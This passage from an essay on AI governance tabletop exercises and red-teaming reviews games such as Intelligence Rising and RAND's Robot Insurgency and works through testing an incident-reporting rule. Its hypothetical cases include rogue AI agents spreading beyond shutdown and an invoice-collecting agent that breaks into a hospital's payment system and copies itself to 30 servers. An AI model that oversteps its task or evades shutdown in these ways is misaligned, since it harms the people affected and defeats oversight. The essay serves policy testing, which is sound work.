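| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | Cyber Surprise |

The rows add up to 82, but the number of separate games could be much lower. Business and Civil Society appears in both sets of 26, and a Cyber Surprise run could count towards the loss-of-control report as well as its own. Similarly, attendance at the four series in the 1993 study adds up to 345, but only 239 individuals took part. Double counting also makes agreement look stronger than it is. If two reports contain the same warning about powerful AI companies, some of the evidence may come from the same people in the same game.

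### Stated needs and tested measures

These exercises show what players ask for and where they disagree, but some of RAND's findings go beyond this. For example, one finding from the Societal Warfare games is that foreign propaganda succeeds because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. This may well be true, but the games couldn't show it, because the players were acting as members of the Principals Committee and there was no real public to persuade. The players could only offer an informed opinion about how people respond to propaganda.

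Players' actions during a session can be stronger evidence than their opinions about the outside world. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Because the officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Observers saw this delay directly, but it doesn't prove that a threshold would have led to better decisions.

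Only further runs with a threshold in force could show that. Smith and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in the Robot Insurgency runs. They planned to judge which policies were best once they had enough runs of a single scenario. They also planned to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to attribute the attack quickly or assuming that the government had already invested in protecting infrastructure.

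RAND doesn't appear to have published either analysis. The reports from 2026 cover more games and contain many recommendations, but the recommendations are based on what players thought was necessary. The economic report, for instance, recommends piloting universal basic income and shorter working weeks before a crisis. A pilot seems a reasonable next step for ideas that the games didn't test.

The planned reruns would be valuable for testing whether having a capability changes players' decisions, but they wouldn't test whether the capability works. If the organisers tell the players that they can now identify the attacker within hours, the players may make different decisions. That can't show that a real agency could identify the attacker that quickly, because the organisers gave the players the ability.

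A prewritten second turn can also make it impossible for a measure to succeed. Suppose a group plays Robot Insurgency with the Reporting measure in force. In the first turn, a company notices that its agents are behaving strangely and tells the regulator, which orders a shutdown within an hour. In the scripted second turn, the agents have still spread around the world. The organisers could instead write two versions of the second turn and choose between them by a rule fixed in advance. For example, the agents might remain contained if the regulator orders a shutdown on the first day. The rule would itself be a guess about how well shutdowns work, but other designers could see the guess and change it.

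The European exercises get a little closer to a test. In the first turn, criminals carry out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has funded and promoted. The government has some influence over the developer, but acting against the company means admitting a failure of its own. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government loses its leverage. Officials therefore face one situation in which pressure on a developer can help and another in which it can't, much like the move from Slow to Spread in the worked example. But every group plays the turns in the same order, and none has a specific law to apply. The exercise can show how officials react to losing their leverage, but not how much harm a particular rule would have prevented.

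### The case for two hours

Despite these limits, people with demanding jobs can attend a short exercise, since it takes two hours and requires no preparation. Current political appointees and civil servants took part in Robot Insurgency, and the three European sessions each brought together 15 to 20 senior officials. A full-scale wargame lasting several days would probably attract their deputies instead, or former officials with more free time.

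Short exercises are also easy to repeat. Girven counted more than 1,400 player hours in the first 52 runs, which works out at 13 or 14 players in each. Repetition helps to separate concerns that keep coming up from those that only one group raises. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups raised attribution, but only one pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised ordinary communications. The second point may matter just as much, but this result suggests that a government relying on a single exercise could easily miss it.

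Smith and colleagues at RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, and RAND also used evolving versions in 1995. This is a good way to improve an exercise, but it makes the groups harder to compare. Organisers who want both improvement and comparable groups could revise the materials during a few practice runs and then keep them fixed.

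Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, an exercise can be worthwhile even if its report contains nothing new, because officials have practised making decisions together. An exercise can also help people who are drafting a measure. The European officials, for example, found that they depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Someone writing the Reporting measure could specify what a company must disclose and how soon, then test the revised text in an exercise in which it can fail.

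The short timescale is harder to fix. The Robot Insurgency story lasts about a week, which is long enough to test an emergency shutdown order but too short for a company to move abroad to avoid a licence, or for a state to build a secret data centre. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game about how AGI could change relations between states.

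## How can a one-day exercise cover years or decades?

Designers fit the slower effects of a governance measure into a day by making each turn stand for a long period, skipping some years or starting the story close to the crisis. In each case, somebody has to decide what happened in the time the players didn't act out.

### Making the years pass

The simplest way is to have each turn represent a year or more. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, describes sessions that last about four hours and often span ten to fourteen years, with two years to a round. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an earlier, looser version with four to eight turns of one or two years each. One game, in which three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU,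 ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, China preparing to found a small city on Mars, and reports that somebody had built AGI.

A long turn hides anything that happens quickly. The Reporting measure depends on stopping a dangerous system within hours or days, so in a two-year turn the facilitator would have to settle this in a sentence. The problem is worse in Race, where most experts expect AGI within two years, because a single turn would cover that whole period. The organisers could give every future six turns but have each turn cover two years in Slow and four months in Race. Each group would then make the same number of decisions, although the rules would have to reflect how little a government can do in four months.

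The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, starts its exercise late in the story instead. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a Montréal group's announcement of a session, gives a start date of January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leadership and its safety team, among others, in monthly turns that leave room for bargaining and delay. But because the story opens so late, an organiser who wanted to test the Treaty would need to put the Treaty's history in the briefing, including who had signed and how many inspectors were at work.

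An exercise can cover many years by skipping ahead, so that players make early decisions and then face the results without playing through the years between. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban's *Utopia or Oblivion?* describes a game that the Canadian Department of National Defence and Johns Hopkins University hosted in 2021. Teams dealt with climate change, new technologies that non-state groups had turned into weapons, and changing ideas of sovereignty. The story opened in 2026 and jumped to 2036 halfway through, when the players had to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. The game ran from 25 March to 10 April, but a one-day exercise could make the same jump over lunch. Players can't change course during the skipped decade, though, whereas a real regulator who saw the Licence failing in 2029 would probably try to amend it.

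The European Commission's Scenario Exploration System is a board game that combines long time steps with fixed scenarios. Players representing policymakers, business and civil society pursue their own long-term goals in one scenario and can then try again in a contrasting one. Another player represents the public and judges their actions. Of the games discussed here, this is the closest to the worked example's plan of playing the same measure in Slow, Race and Spread, but its purpose is to help people think about the long term.

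Many designers connect the turns with a technology tree, a chart of which technologies depend on which others. Players can't build a technology until somebody has developed the ones it depends on, so nobody can build AGI in the first turn. The designer should include some routes that don't need an enormous training run, or the tree will bias the exercise in favour of the Licence.

Resources also carry over from turn to turn. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players of Intelligence Rising, a team that develops a general language model gains a unit of research talent. It can then turn the model into a product that adds to its budget, or into automated propaganda that adds to its political influence. The team uses these gains for its actions in the next turn. Problems can carry over too. Intelligence Rising has "concerns", which are harms that follow from AI products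 unless the players address them. A facilitator can also keep a list of secret acts, so that a state that hides a data centre in turn two may be found out in turn four.

### Who decides what happens?

Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' actions. A single action can show how the four common methods differ. Suppose the Treaty is in force in Race, and State A sends inspectors to a steelworks where it correctly suspects State B of hiding a data centre.

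Under **fixed rules**, State A might roll one die for each unit of budget it spends on the inspection, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. If it spends two units and needs only one success, its chance of finding the data centre is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. With three units, the chance is 70%. The same rules apply to every group, and anyone can check the calculation. But the designer chose those odds before the game, perhaps with little evidence. If State A's players have the clever idea of comparing the site's electricity use with its steel output, their odds don't improve.

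Under **free judgement**, the facilitator listens to both teams and decides what happens, for example that the inspectors got in after three weeks, by which time State B had removed the chips. This is quick and rewards good ideas. However, another facilitator might have let the inspectors in on the first day, and the players can't tell whether the result reflects a weak Treaty or the facilitator's low opinion of treaties. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That is a reasonable view, but experts could dispute it, and the players had to accept it.

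**Argued odds.** In a matrix game, a player states what should happen and gives reasons, and opponents give reasons against. In one common version, the player then rolls two dice and needs a total of 7 or more, adding one for each strong argument and subtracting one for each good objection. State A might argue that the site draws power at a constant rate, that no ore arrives, and that a former employee has described the computers. State B might object that the Treaty gives it ten days' notice. With three arguments and one objection, State A succeeds on a roll of 5 or more, a probability of 30/36, or 83%. With no arguments or objections, the probability would be 21/36, or 58%. The reasons go on record, so a reader can dispute them later. But the method favours people who argue well, and three good arguments don't always make an event more likely than one decisive argument. Gruetzemacher and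 colleagues use "matrix game" differently, for games in which the adjudicator works out results from a table of the resources each side commits.

**A separate umpire team**, which wargamers call a white cell, can decide the results of players' actions. A former weapons inspector, a chip engineer and a specialist on State B might confer in private, agree that the inspectors have a 65% chance of success and roll dice for the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that organisers use a white cell when they need objectivity or when players might doubt the facilitator. However, this is slow. If four teams each take two actions and each ruling takes ten minutes, adjudication takes 80 minutes per turn.

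A one-day test would probably have to mix these methods, with fixed rules for the few points the measure depends on and quick judgement for the rest. Since the designer sets the odds of detection, the organisers could play the Treaty once at 30% and once at 80%. If State B cheats at 30% and complies at 80%, the drafters learn roughly how good the inspectors need to be, and an engineer can then examine that question outside the game.

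### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the best-documented rules of any long-horizon AI game. It normally has four teams, usually with two or three members each. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A turn goes as follows.

1. The teams negotiate with one another and plan in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, in its own words. It might lobby for a law, steal a rival's research or blockade a port.
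3. Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on the technology tree.
4. All teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep some choices secret, but the players' briefing requires at least one action per round to be public.
5. The facilitator resolves everything at once, often with dice, tells teams privately about secret results and describes the new state of the world.

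Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, which affect its chances of success. The technology tree has two lanes, one for language and understanding the world and one for systems that learn by acting in more and more complex environments. At the top are AGI and "comprehensive AI services", a collection of AI systems that could transform society as much as AGI. Each turn covers two years, and every second turn a dice roll, adjusted for events in the game, decides the US election.

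According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops one of the two top technologies. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a top technology without enough safety work.

At first the game had almost none of these rules. Players chose any role and any action, and the result depended on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". CSER reports that codifying the game made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. The rules still left a lot to facilitators' judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and how they decided whether an advanced system was safe. These differences matter because a ruling on safety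 can decide whether everyone loses.

### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be concerned about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, four AI companies and two insurance companies. About half of the games were in the UK. At least 39 included someone working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who had also helped design the game.

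The clearest pattern was racing. When companies published all their research, they almost always began competing to advance as fast as possible. Late in quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI first. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the finished system a chance to delay its release because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew about the risks and had spent the game urging others to take them seriously. Some groups did agree to pause development before the final stage, which often led to better outcomes.

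Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party to the agreement whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tried to cheat. The question may have given some players the idea, but real governments don't need prompting to consider it. A test of the Treaty could use the same procedure and vary only the strength of the inspections.

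Espionage was one of the most common events. States and companies stole research, and teams often discovered late in the game that a rival had taken the model they had spent years developing. Governments tended to react to the previous problem. Some government players were still working on misinformation or data rules while companies automated large numbers of jobs. In a typical example, global stability started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

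The game's rules would make governments look slow even if talented officials were playing. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. A government gets only two policy actions per turn, which works out to one a year, and has to use them for elections and foreign crises as well as AI. Research doesn't use up policy actions. Under the players' briefing, teams must assign all their researchers every turn, so a team that wants to slow down has to give them something else to work on.

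The facilitators found that governments could take over AI companies in China but seldom managed it in the United States. They had required American attempts to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress and legal challenges by the company. So this result, too, mostly reflects the designers' own view of American politics, though it may well be realistic.

The refusal to delay is better evidence, because the rules gave players a reason to accept the offer. Everyone lost if a system was unsafe. Players who released one anyway must have thought that a rival would do so first, that they would roll well, or that it didn't matter much so near the end of the session. The last possibility is a problem in any game with a known final turn, and asking the players immediately afterwards would help to rule it out. Players on the Chinese government and company teams also formed a bloc,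 spending most of their turns at the same table although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. This shows what mostly Western players expect of China, which may differ from how Chinese officials and companies would behave.

None of these results come from testing a specified measure, because players wrote their own policies in the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues included. An agreement in one game might have had little in common with an agreement in another. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that drew on research into governing advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded every game that used it. The finding about cheating applies to agreements that a few groups drafted under time pressure, so it would be a mistake to cite it against a treaty with a carefully written inspection system.

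The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often requires rival states to promise to respect each other's autonomy after one of them has built transformative AI, but they worry that the winner might break the promise. Intelligence Rising can't reveal much about this, because the story usually ends soon after somebody releases such a system. RAND's Tsunami, from 2025, is better suited to the question because it covers the deployment of AGI as well as its development. It deals with national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami is exploratory, though, so testing a particular promise would require a version that gives players its text from the start.

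### How errors build up over turns

A wrong ruling in the first turn affects every later turn. If a facilitator wrongly decides that a theft succeeded, the thief has a better model, its rival spends the next turn on defence, and a treaty that both might have signed never comes up. If four teams each take two policy actions per turn, the facilitator makes eight rulings per turn and 40 over five turns, not counting research. The table shows the chance that every ruling so far has been sound, assuming that each is equally likely to be sound and that errors are independent.

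| Chance that one ruling is sound | After turn 1 (8 rulings) | After turn 3 (24 rulings) | After turn 5 (40 rulings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| 95% | 66% | 29% | 13% |
| 90% | 43% | 8% | 1% |

These figures are too pessimistic in that many rulings hardly matter and some errors cancel out, but too optimistic in that one facilitator's errors are rarely independent. A facilitator who overestimates espionage will do so every time. A constant error in the pace of progress also compounds. If AI capability would really double each turn but the rules make it triple, the game's AI is 1.5 times as capable as it should be after one turn and about 7.6 times after five.

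Later turns are also harder to judge. When a team restricts chip exports in the first turn, the facilitator can compare this with real export controls and how other countries responded. By the fifth turn, the facilitator may have to decide how a government with a half-finished AGI would respond to a cyberattack by a rival that has nationalised its largest company, a situation nobody has experienced. The briefing covers only the opening, and by then the facilitator has made up most of the facts about the world. Dice add more chance at the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a roll decided whether humanity survived in virtually all of the races they describe.

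A comparison with a baseline run removes some of this error. If the facilitator overestimates espionage both with the Treaty and without it, the difference between the two runs may still be useful. This doesn't work when the error affects the run with the measure more than the baseline run. Under the Treaty, for example, a state that has stopped training has more to gain from stealing a model, so a facilitator who makes theft too easy makes the Treaty look worse.

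Organisers can reduce this problem by giving early turns more weight than late ones and by logging every ruling. Avin and colleagues ended each session of the earlier game with a discussion in which players recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. This is an easy way to find rulings worth re-examining. If the Treaty seemed to collapse because inspectors missed a data centre in turn two, the organisers could restart from that point with a new group and have the inspectors find it. If the Treaty collapses again, the missed data centre probably wasn't the main cause.

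### When AI moves faster than the game

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to take rapid change seriously, and a short timeline kept world politics familiar. In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed the fast pace as a limitation of the game, and they pointed it out to players after every session. By 2024 the facilitators had found, to their dismay, that the game's pace was closer to real events than their estimates were.

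The game got the pace roughly right but represented the companies developing AI less accurately. Its teams played large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that small start-ups led much of the real innovation. They also found it hard to represent the growing role of companies that release open models. For the Licence, these gaps matter more than an error of a year or two in the date of AGI, because a game with only two large companies can't show whether the regulator would miss a third that nobody had heard of.

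A game's timeline can also run ahead of events. Earlier sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise opened in April 2027, with a company that had just built a superhuman programmer, while the Montréal session opens with a similar system in January 2028. Moving a start date is easy, but it makes the old and new runs harder to compare. Defining turns by what AI can do is safer. For example, turn three could begin when AI does half the work of AI research instead of in 2029, a date that may no longer fit if AI reaches that point a year early.

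The players also changed over the four years of the study, arriving with more knowledge of AI risk and becoming more confident in their roles. In the first turns, especially before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. The organisers of the worked example should therefore alternate baseline and Treaty runs. If they played all the baseline runs in the spring and all the Treaty runs in the autumn, they could easily mistake the effects of six months of news for an effect of the Treaty.

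## How does a red team look for a proposal's weak points?

An exercise takes a lot of preparation, so it makes sense to find a measure's obvious faults before running one. A red team of three or four people can do this in an afternoon by following six steps.

1. State the measure precisely: who must do what, by when, and what happens if they refuse.
2. List the assumptions that must be true for it to work.
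3. For everyone the measure affects, write down what they want and give them a chance to evade it.
4. Start the story and keep asking what happens next.
5. Record the first point at which the measure fails.
6. Repair the measure and run it again from the beginning.

The first failure matters most, because everything after it happens when the measure has already stopped working. Testing the repaired measure is easy to skip, but a repair usually adds new duties, and people can evade those too. The team should include someone who dislikes the measure, because its drafters know too well what each clause is supposed to mean.

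### Finding the assumptions

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The method concentrates on the critical assumptions that could plausibly fail within a plan's lifetime. Besides choosing signposts, the planner looks for shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

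The Reporting measure, for example, assumes that a company will notice when its AI causes a serious incident. A signpost would be the regulator repeatedly learning about incidents from newspapers. A shaping action would be to make companies keep records of what their AI agents do, and a hedge would be a team of investigators who can act without a report.

The method works less well on assumptions that nobody has thought to write down. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, can help to find these. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out their reasons. In a premortem of the Treaty, participants might write that an inspector sold commercial secrets, or that a new president withdrew to win an election. Klein cited research from 1989 in which imagining that an event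 had already happened made people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. This doesn't prove that premortems lead to better policies, because the research was about explaining outcomes, but they take very little time and effort.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a more demanding version. A proposal's author tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and looks for places where the story becomes hard to write. The essay describes six kinds of weakness this can reveal.

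| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Applause light (an appeal to values that nobody opposes) | "Democratic" multinational development of AGI, with no account of how it would work |
| Bad analogy | Retraining displaced workers, although AGI could also do their new jobs |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI, with no idea of what to do with the lead |
| Optimistic assumptions | An agreement whose members never look for a way out |
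| Inconsistency | A US-China pause that needs technology nobody has built |
| Missing the main problem | Liability law as the answer to a race between companies that may lose control of their AI |

The inconsistency came from the organisation's own work. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree a pause before either had built a superhuman programmer. They then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They revised the story to include an earlier crash programme to develop it, and this also changed what they thought governments should do now. The example supports using the method, because an abstract argument for a pause can be persuasive without anyone working out what has to come first.

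The liability example is set in the world of *AI 2027*, where an American company is using an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold but doesn't know whether it can trust the system. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the American company continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it loses its lead. Strict liability might have prevented some earlier risky product releases, but the AI Futures Project doubts it would help at this point.

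Supporters of liability could fairly reply that they never claimed it would end an arms race, and that almost any ordinary law would fail if it had to solve everything. The essay accepts that scenario scrutiny is most useful for grand plans, and suggests a different check for modest ones. The author adds the measure to the story they consider most likely. If the ending stays the same, they look for a story in which the measure does matter, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to distort the original to produce it.

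A simpler check is to compare the test with its baseline run. If a dangerous system runs for ten days in the baseline and four with Reporting, the measure has helped, even if the scenario still ends badly. But when supporters say that a measure is only part of a package, they should specify the other parts. Otherwise the supporters of each measure can assume that another one will deal with the hardest problem.

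The essay recommends looking for optimistic assumptions by asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A reader objected that governments don't behave like this, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls. The reader thought a personal insult from China's leader on television could shift American policy even if America's incentives had hardly changed.

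The essay allows for actors who make mistakes or fail to coordinate, as long as the writer explains why. This partly answers the objection, especially if the red team considers the incentives of people as well as states. For example, a president may want to look strong, and an official may want to avoid blame. The team can also write a second version in which a leader abandons the Treaty on impulse, because the drafters need to know if their measure works only when everyone calculates well.

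The organisation has reservations about these stories. Readers can't tell which details the argument depends on, so they may argue about trivial ones, and busy officials may not read a long story. Writing one can also make writers more confident about parts they haven't thought through, or focus them too much on a single future. Even a convincing story is only a minimum requirement. The essay compares it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should ask for but which isn't enough to win the contract.

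### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project applied the method to its own advice in *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario that its writers call a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. They do this by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tracking down existing ones and moving them to data centres that each side can audit, as Scott Alexander, a contributor to the project, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

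Cheating gets the most thorough scrutiny. The writers assume that China will hide as many chips as it can. They estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason they don't let the delay last much longer. In the scenario, they put a covert project's chance of victory below 10% and conclude that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog spotted an incentive they had missed. China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow down the Americans. The writers say in *Additional research for Plan A* that they remain very uncertain about covert projects.

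They also asked what would happen if the agreement collapsed. By then the world would have many more data centres, so a renewed race could be much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that a hundred times as much computing might make AI research ten times as fast. Under the plan, the new data centres would have kill switches that either country could use. A cruder alternative is to put the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. That alternative needs testing too. One critic quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put there because Canada is a soft target.

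Alexander explains that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else follows their incentives. Plan A can therefore explore what might happen if Washington adopted the plan, but it can't show that Washington would adopt it or keep to it. Several critics focused on this limitation. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about relative power.

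Others thought the terms were too vague. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the countries publish their research, but bargaining power determines which training practices they ban. One of the plan's writers defended the loose structure in a reply on the forum LessWrong and offered to adopt a better one if somebody proposed it. This part of the plan hasn't completed the first step of the procedure above.

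Richard Ngo, who had commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. The writers pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argued that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that detail can make a scenario seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly and defends the value of planning. The value of planning is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't fully answer Krier, since planners can favour their preferred outcome too.

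Kokotajlo himself regrets that nothing important happens in the story before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it would make a deal more likely. He also thinks wargaming tests a plan more rigorously, because someone is assigned to break it. In a written scenario, the same people control both sides.

### Officials who misuse a law

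Red teams usually look for ways companies or states could evade a measure. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former senior employee of the US Federal Trade Commission, instead looks at how officials could abuse one. He tests SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms".

In the first scenario, a security company's faulty update stops millions of computers from starting and causes $400 million in damage. A small subcontractor had checked the update with a tool that relied on a large developer's AI model. The bill set a threshold of $500 million in damage, but it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". An ambitious prosecutor ignores the subcontractor, pursues the rich and famous developer, and argues that $400 million is close enough. The prosecutor uses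 the accident as evidence that the developer was careless. The developer may settle to avoid an expensive trial, even if it expects to win.

In the second scenario, an official wants to stop all AI development. Earlier drafts required developers to certify a model's safety before training it, so the official could have claimed that training must wait until the agency accepted the certificate. The later text only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety plan. Chilson thinks this change weakens the official's argument, although the official could still open an investigation and ask a court to halt development in the meantime. The procedure starts with the exact wording because a summary such as "developers must file a safety plan" would obscure this difference.

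Chilson had opposed the bill from the start, and both scenarios involve too much enforcement. A supporter might have tested a developer that completes all the paperwork and releases a dangerous model anyway. Chilson does mention an auditor who wants to keep a client happy, but doesn't work through that case. Asking one supporter and one opponent to write scenarios would be an easy way to make the test more balanced. California's governor vetoed the bill, so nobody will find out how prosecutors would have used it.

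### Testing documents against fixed rules

A red team's findings depend heavily on who is in it. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) used documents and a scoring procedure instead of discussion. Poudyal gathered 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and wrote 15 scenarios, then settled the documents, scenarios and rules before judging any cases.

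The scenarios covered five areas of university life at three levels of AI independence. At the first level, augmentation, a person stays in control, for example when a student uses AI to help draft an assignment. At the second, delegation, the AI produces the assignment and the student reviews it. At the third, autonomous substitution, the AI completes a semester's work. Applying every scenario to every university gave 75 cases.

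Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six questions: whether the documents recognise the situation, give somebody the authority and criteria to decide it, are consistent, set out a procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for revision. He did not average the scores, because clear principles can't make up for having nobody to apply them. A case passed if the rules settled it, or if a named authority could settle it using stated criteria and a process that allowed for review.

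| Level | Settled by rules | Settled by structured discretion | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Poudyal defines the breakpoint as the first level at which the documents clearly fail. Rules on identity and representation broke down earliest, because none of the universities could settle even a case of private help with lectures. Assessment rules lasted longest, and four of the five universities could settle the delegated assignment. Two universities had failed the easier assessment case, so at least one of them still settled the harder one. Documents can therefore settle some cases beyond their breakpoint.

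The most common fault was an authority gap, which appeared in 50 cases. In each, the documents named somebody responsible but gave too little guidance on how to decide. Reporting could easily have the same fault if it named a regulator without specifying what justifies a shutdown.

Other researchers can repeat this test and dispute individual scores, which is much harder with a workshop. But Poudyal wrote the scenarios and scored all the cases alone, used only public documents and set a strict standard. The scores may therefore miss internal procedures or the staff's ability to improvise. The method also has no players, so it can find gaps in a text but not show how people would exploit them.

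ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) describes a "sandbox" from Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University, presented in July 2026 at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations meeting on the information society. The project brings in players from government, industry, civil society, universities and the military, who take part from different places and time zones. The organisers want to see whether a policy or treaty clause holds up when opponents attack it and coalitions split. The announcement claims that no equivalent method exists for testing governance frameworks, which overlooks work such as the Polish bus game. It reports no results, so the project is still a proposal.

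### Reporting in the Spread future

A red team can apply the whole procedure to the invented Reporting measure in Spread, where anyone who can rent a few hundred chips can run the strongest models. The measure's original wording is too vague, so the red team specifies that a company must report within 72 hours of learning that its AI system has caused a death or more than $1 million of damage. The regulator can then order the company to switch the system off within a day. The measure succeeds if the dangerous system has stopped within seven days of the first harm.

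This version assumes that the operator is a company, knows what its system has done, would rather report it than hide it, and can end the danger by switching the system off. The team expects the last assumption to fail because copies of a model can spread.

In the first run, a five-person company uses an AI agent to collect unpaid invoices. On day one, the agent breaks into a hospital's payment system and damages it. The hospital blames ordinary criminals and switches to paper. The company sees only that its agent has collected more money than usual. On day seven, nobody has reported anything and the agent is still running. The measure has failed well before the point the team was worried about, because the company doesn't know it has caused an incident and the hospital has no duty to report one.

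The team therefore extends the duty to hospitals and other essential services, and lets the regulator demand records from firms that rent out chips. LawAI, a legal research institute, has similarly called for combining mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate serious incidents. The team then runs the story twice more.

| Run | First failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company doesn't know about the incident, and the hospital doesn't have to report it | Essential services must report suspected AI attacks, and the regulator can demand rental records |
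| 2 | The company switches off its agent on day six, but copies are running on 30 other servers | The regulator can order rental firms to disconnect servers |
| 3 | Twelve of the 30 servers are abroad, and the firms there ignore the order | Other states agree to enforce such orders |

The last repair would turn Reporting into something close to a treaty, so the team stops there. It also needs to check how much work the first repair would create. Suppose 5,000 essential services each report one suspected attack a month, and each report takes two hours to assess. The regulator would need 10,000 hours a month, but 30 staff working 150 hours each would provide only 4,500. More than half of the reports would go unread, possibly including the hospital's, so the team was too optimistic in the second and third runs when it assumed that the regulator would trace the agent in time.

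Even an unsuccessful shutdown might be useful if the report warned other hospitals in time to protect themselves. Because that is a different aim, the team would have to set a new criterion, such as the share of hospitals that fix the weakness within a week, instead of declaring the old version a success. It should also try the repaired measure in Slow and Race, in case the changes help only in Spread.

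The team invented the dates and the number of servers, so these are much weaker evidence than the gap in the reporting duty, which anyone can find in the text. A full exercise could replace some of the guesses with decisions by people who know the work. The most useful players for this measure would probably be a hospital's IT manager, who can say whether staff would recognise an AI attack, and a lawyer from a firm that rents out chips, who has good reason to question an order to disconnect a paying customer.

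## How are values ranked and outcomes scored?

A red team can use a simple criterion, such as whether a dangerous system stopped within seven days. The outcome of a full exercise is usually harder to judge. In Race, for example, the Treaty might prevent a disaster, but inspectors might read private files in every data centre and the two leading states might keep most of the gains from AI. Whether that is a success depends on how much somebody values safety, privacy and a fair distribution of those gains.

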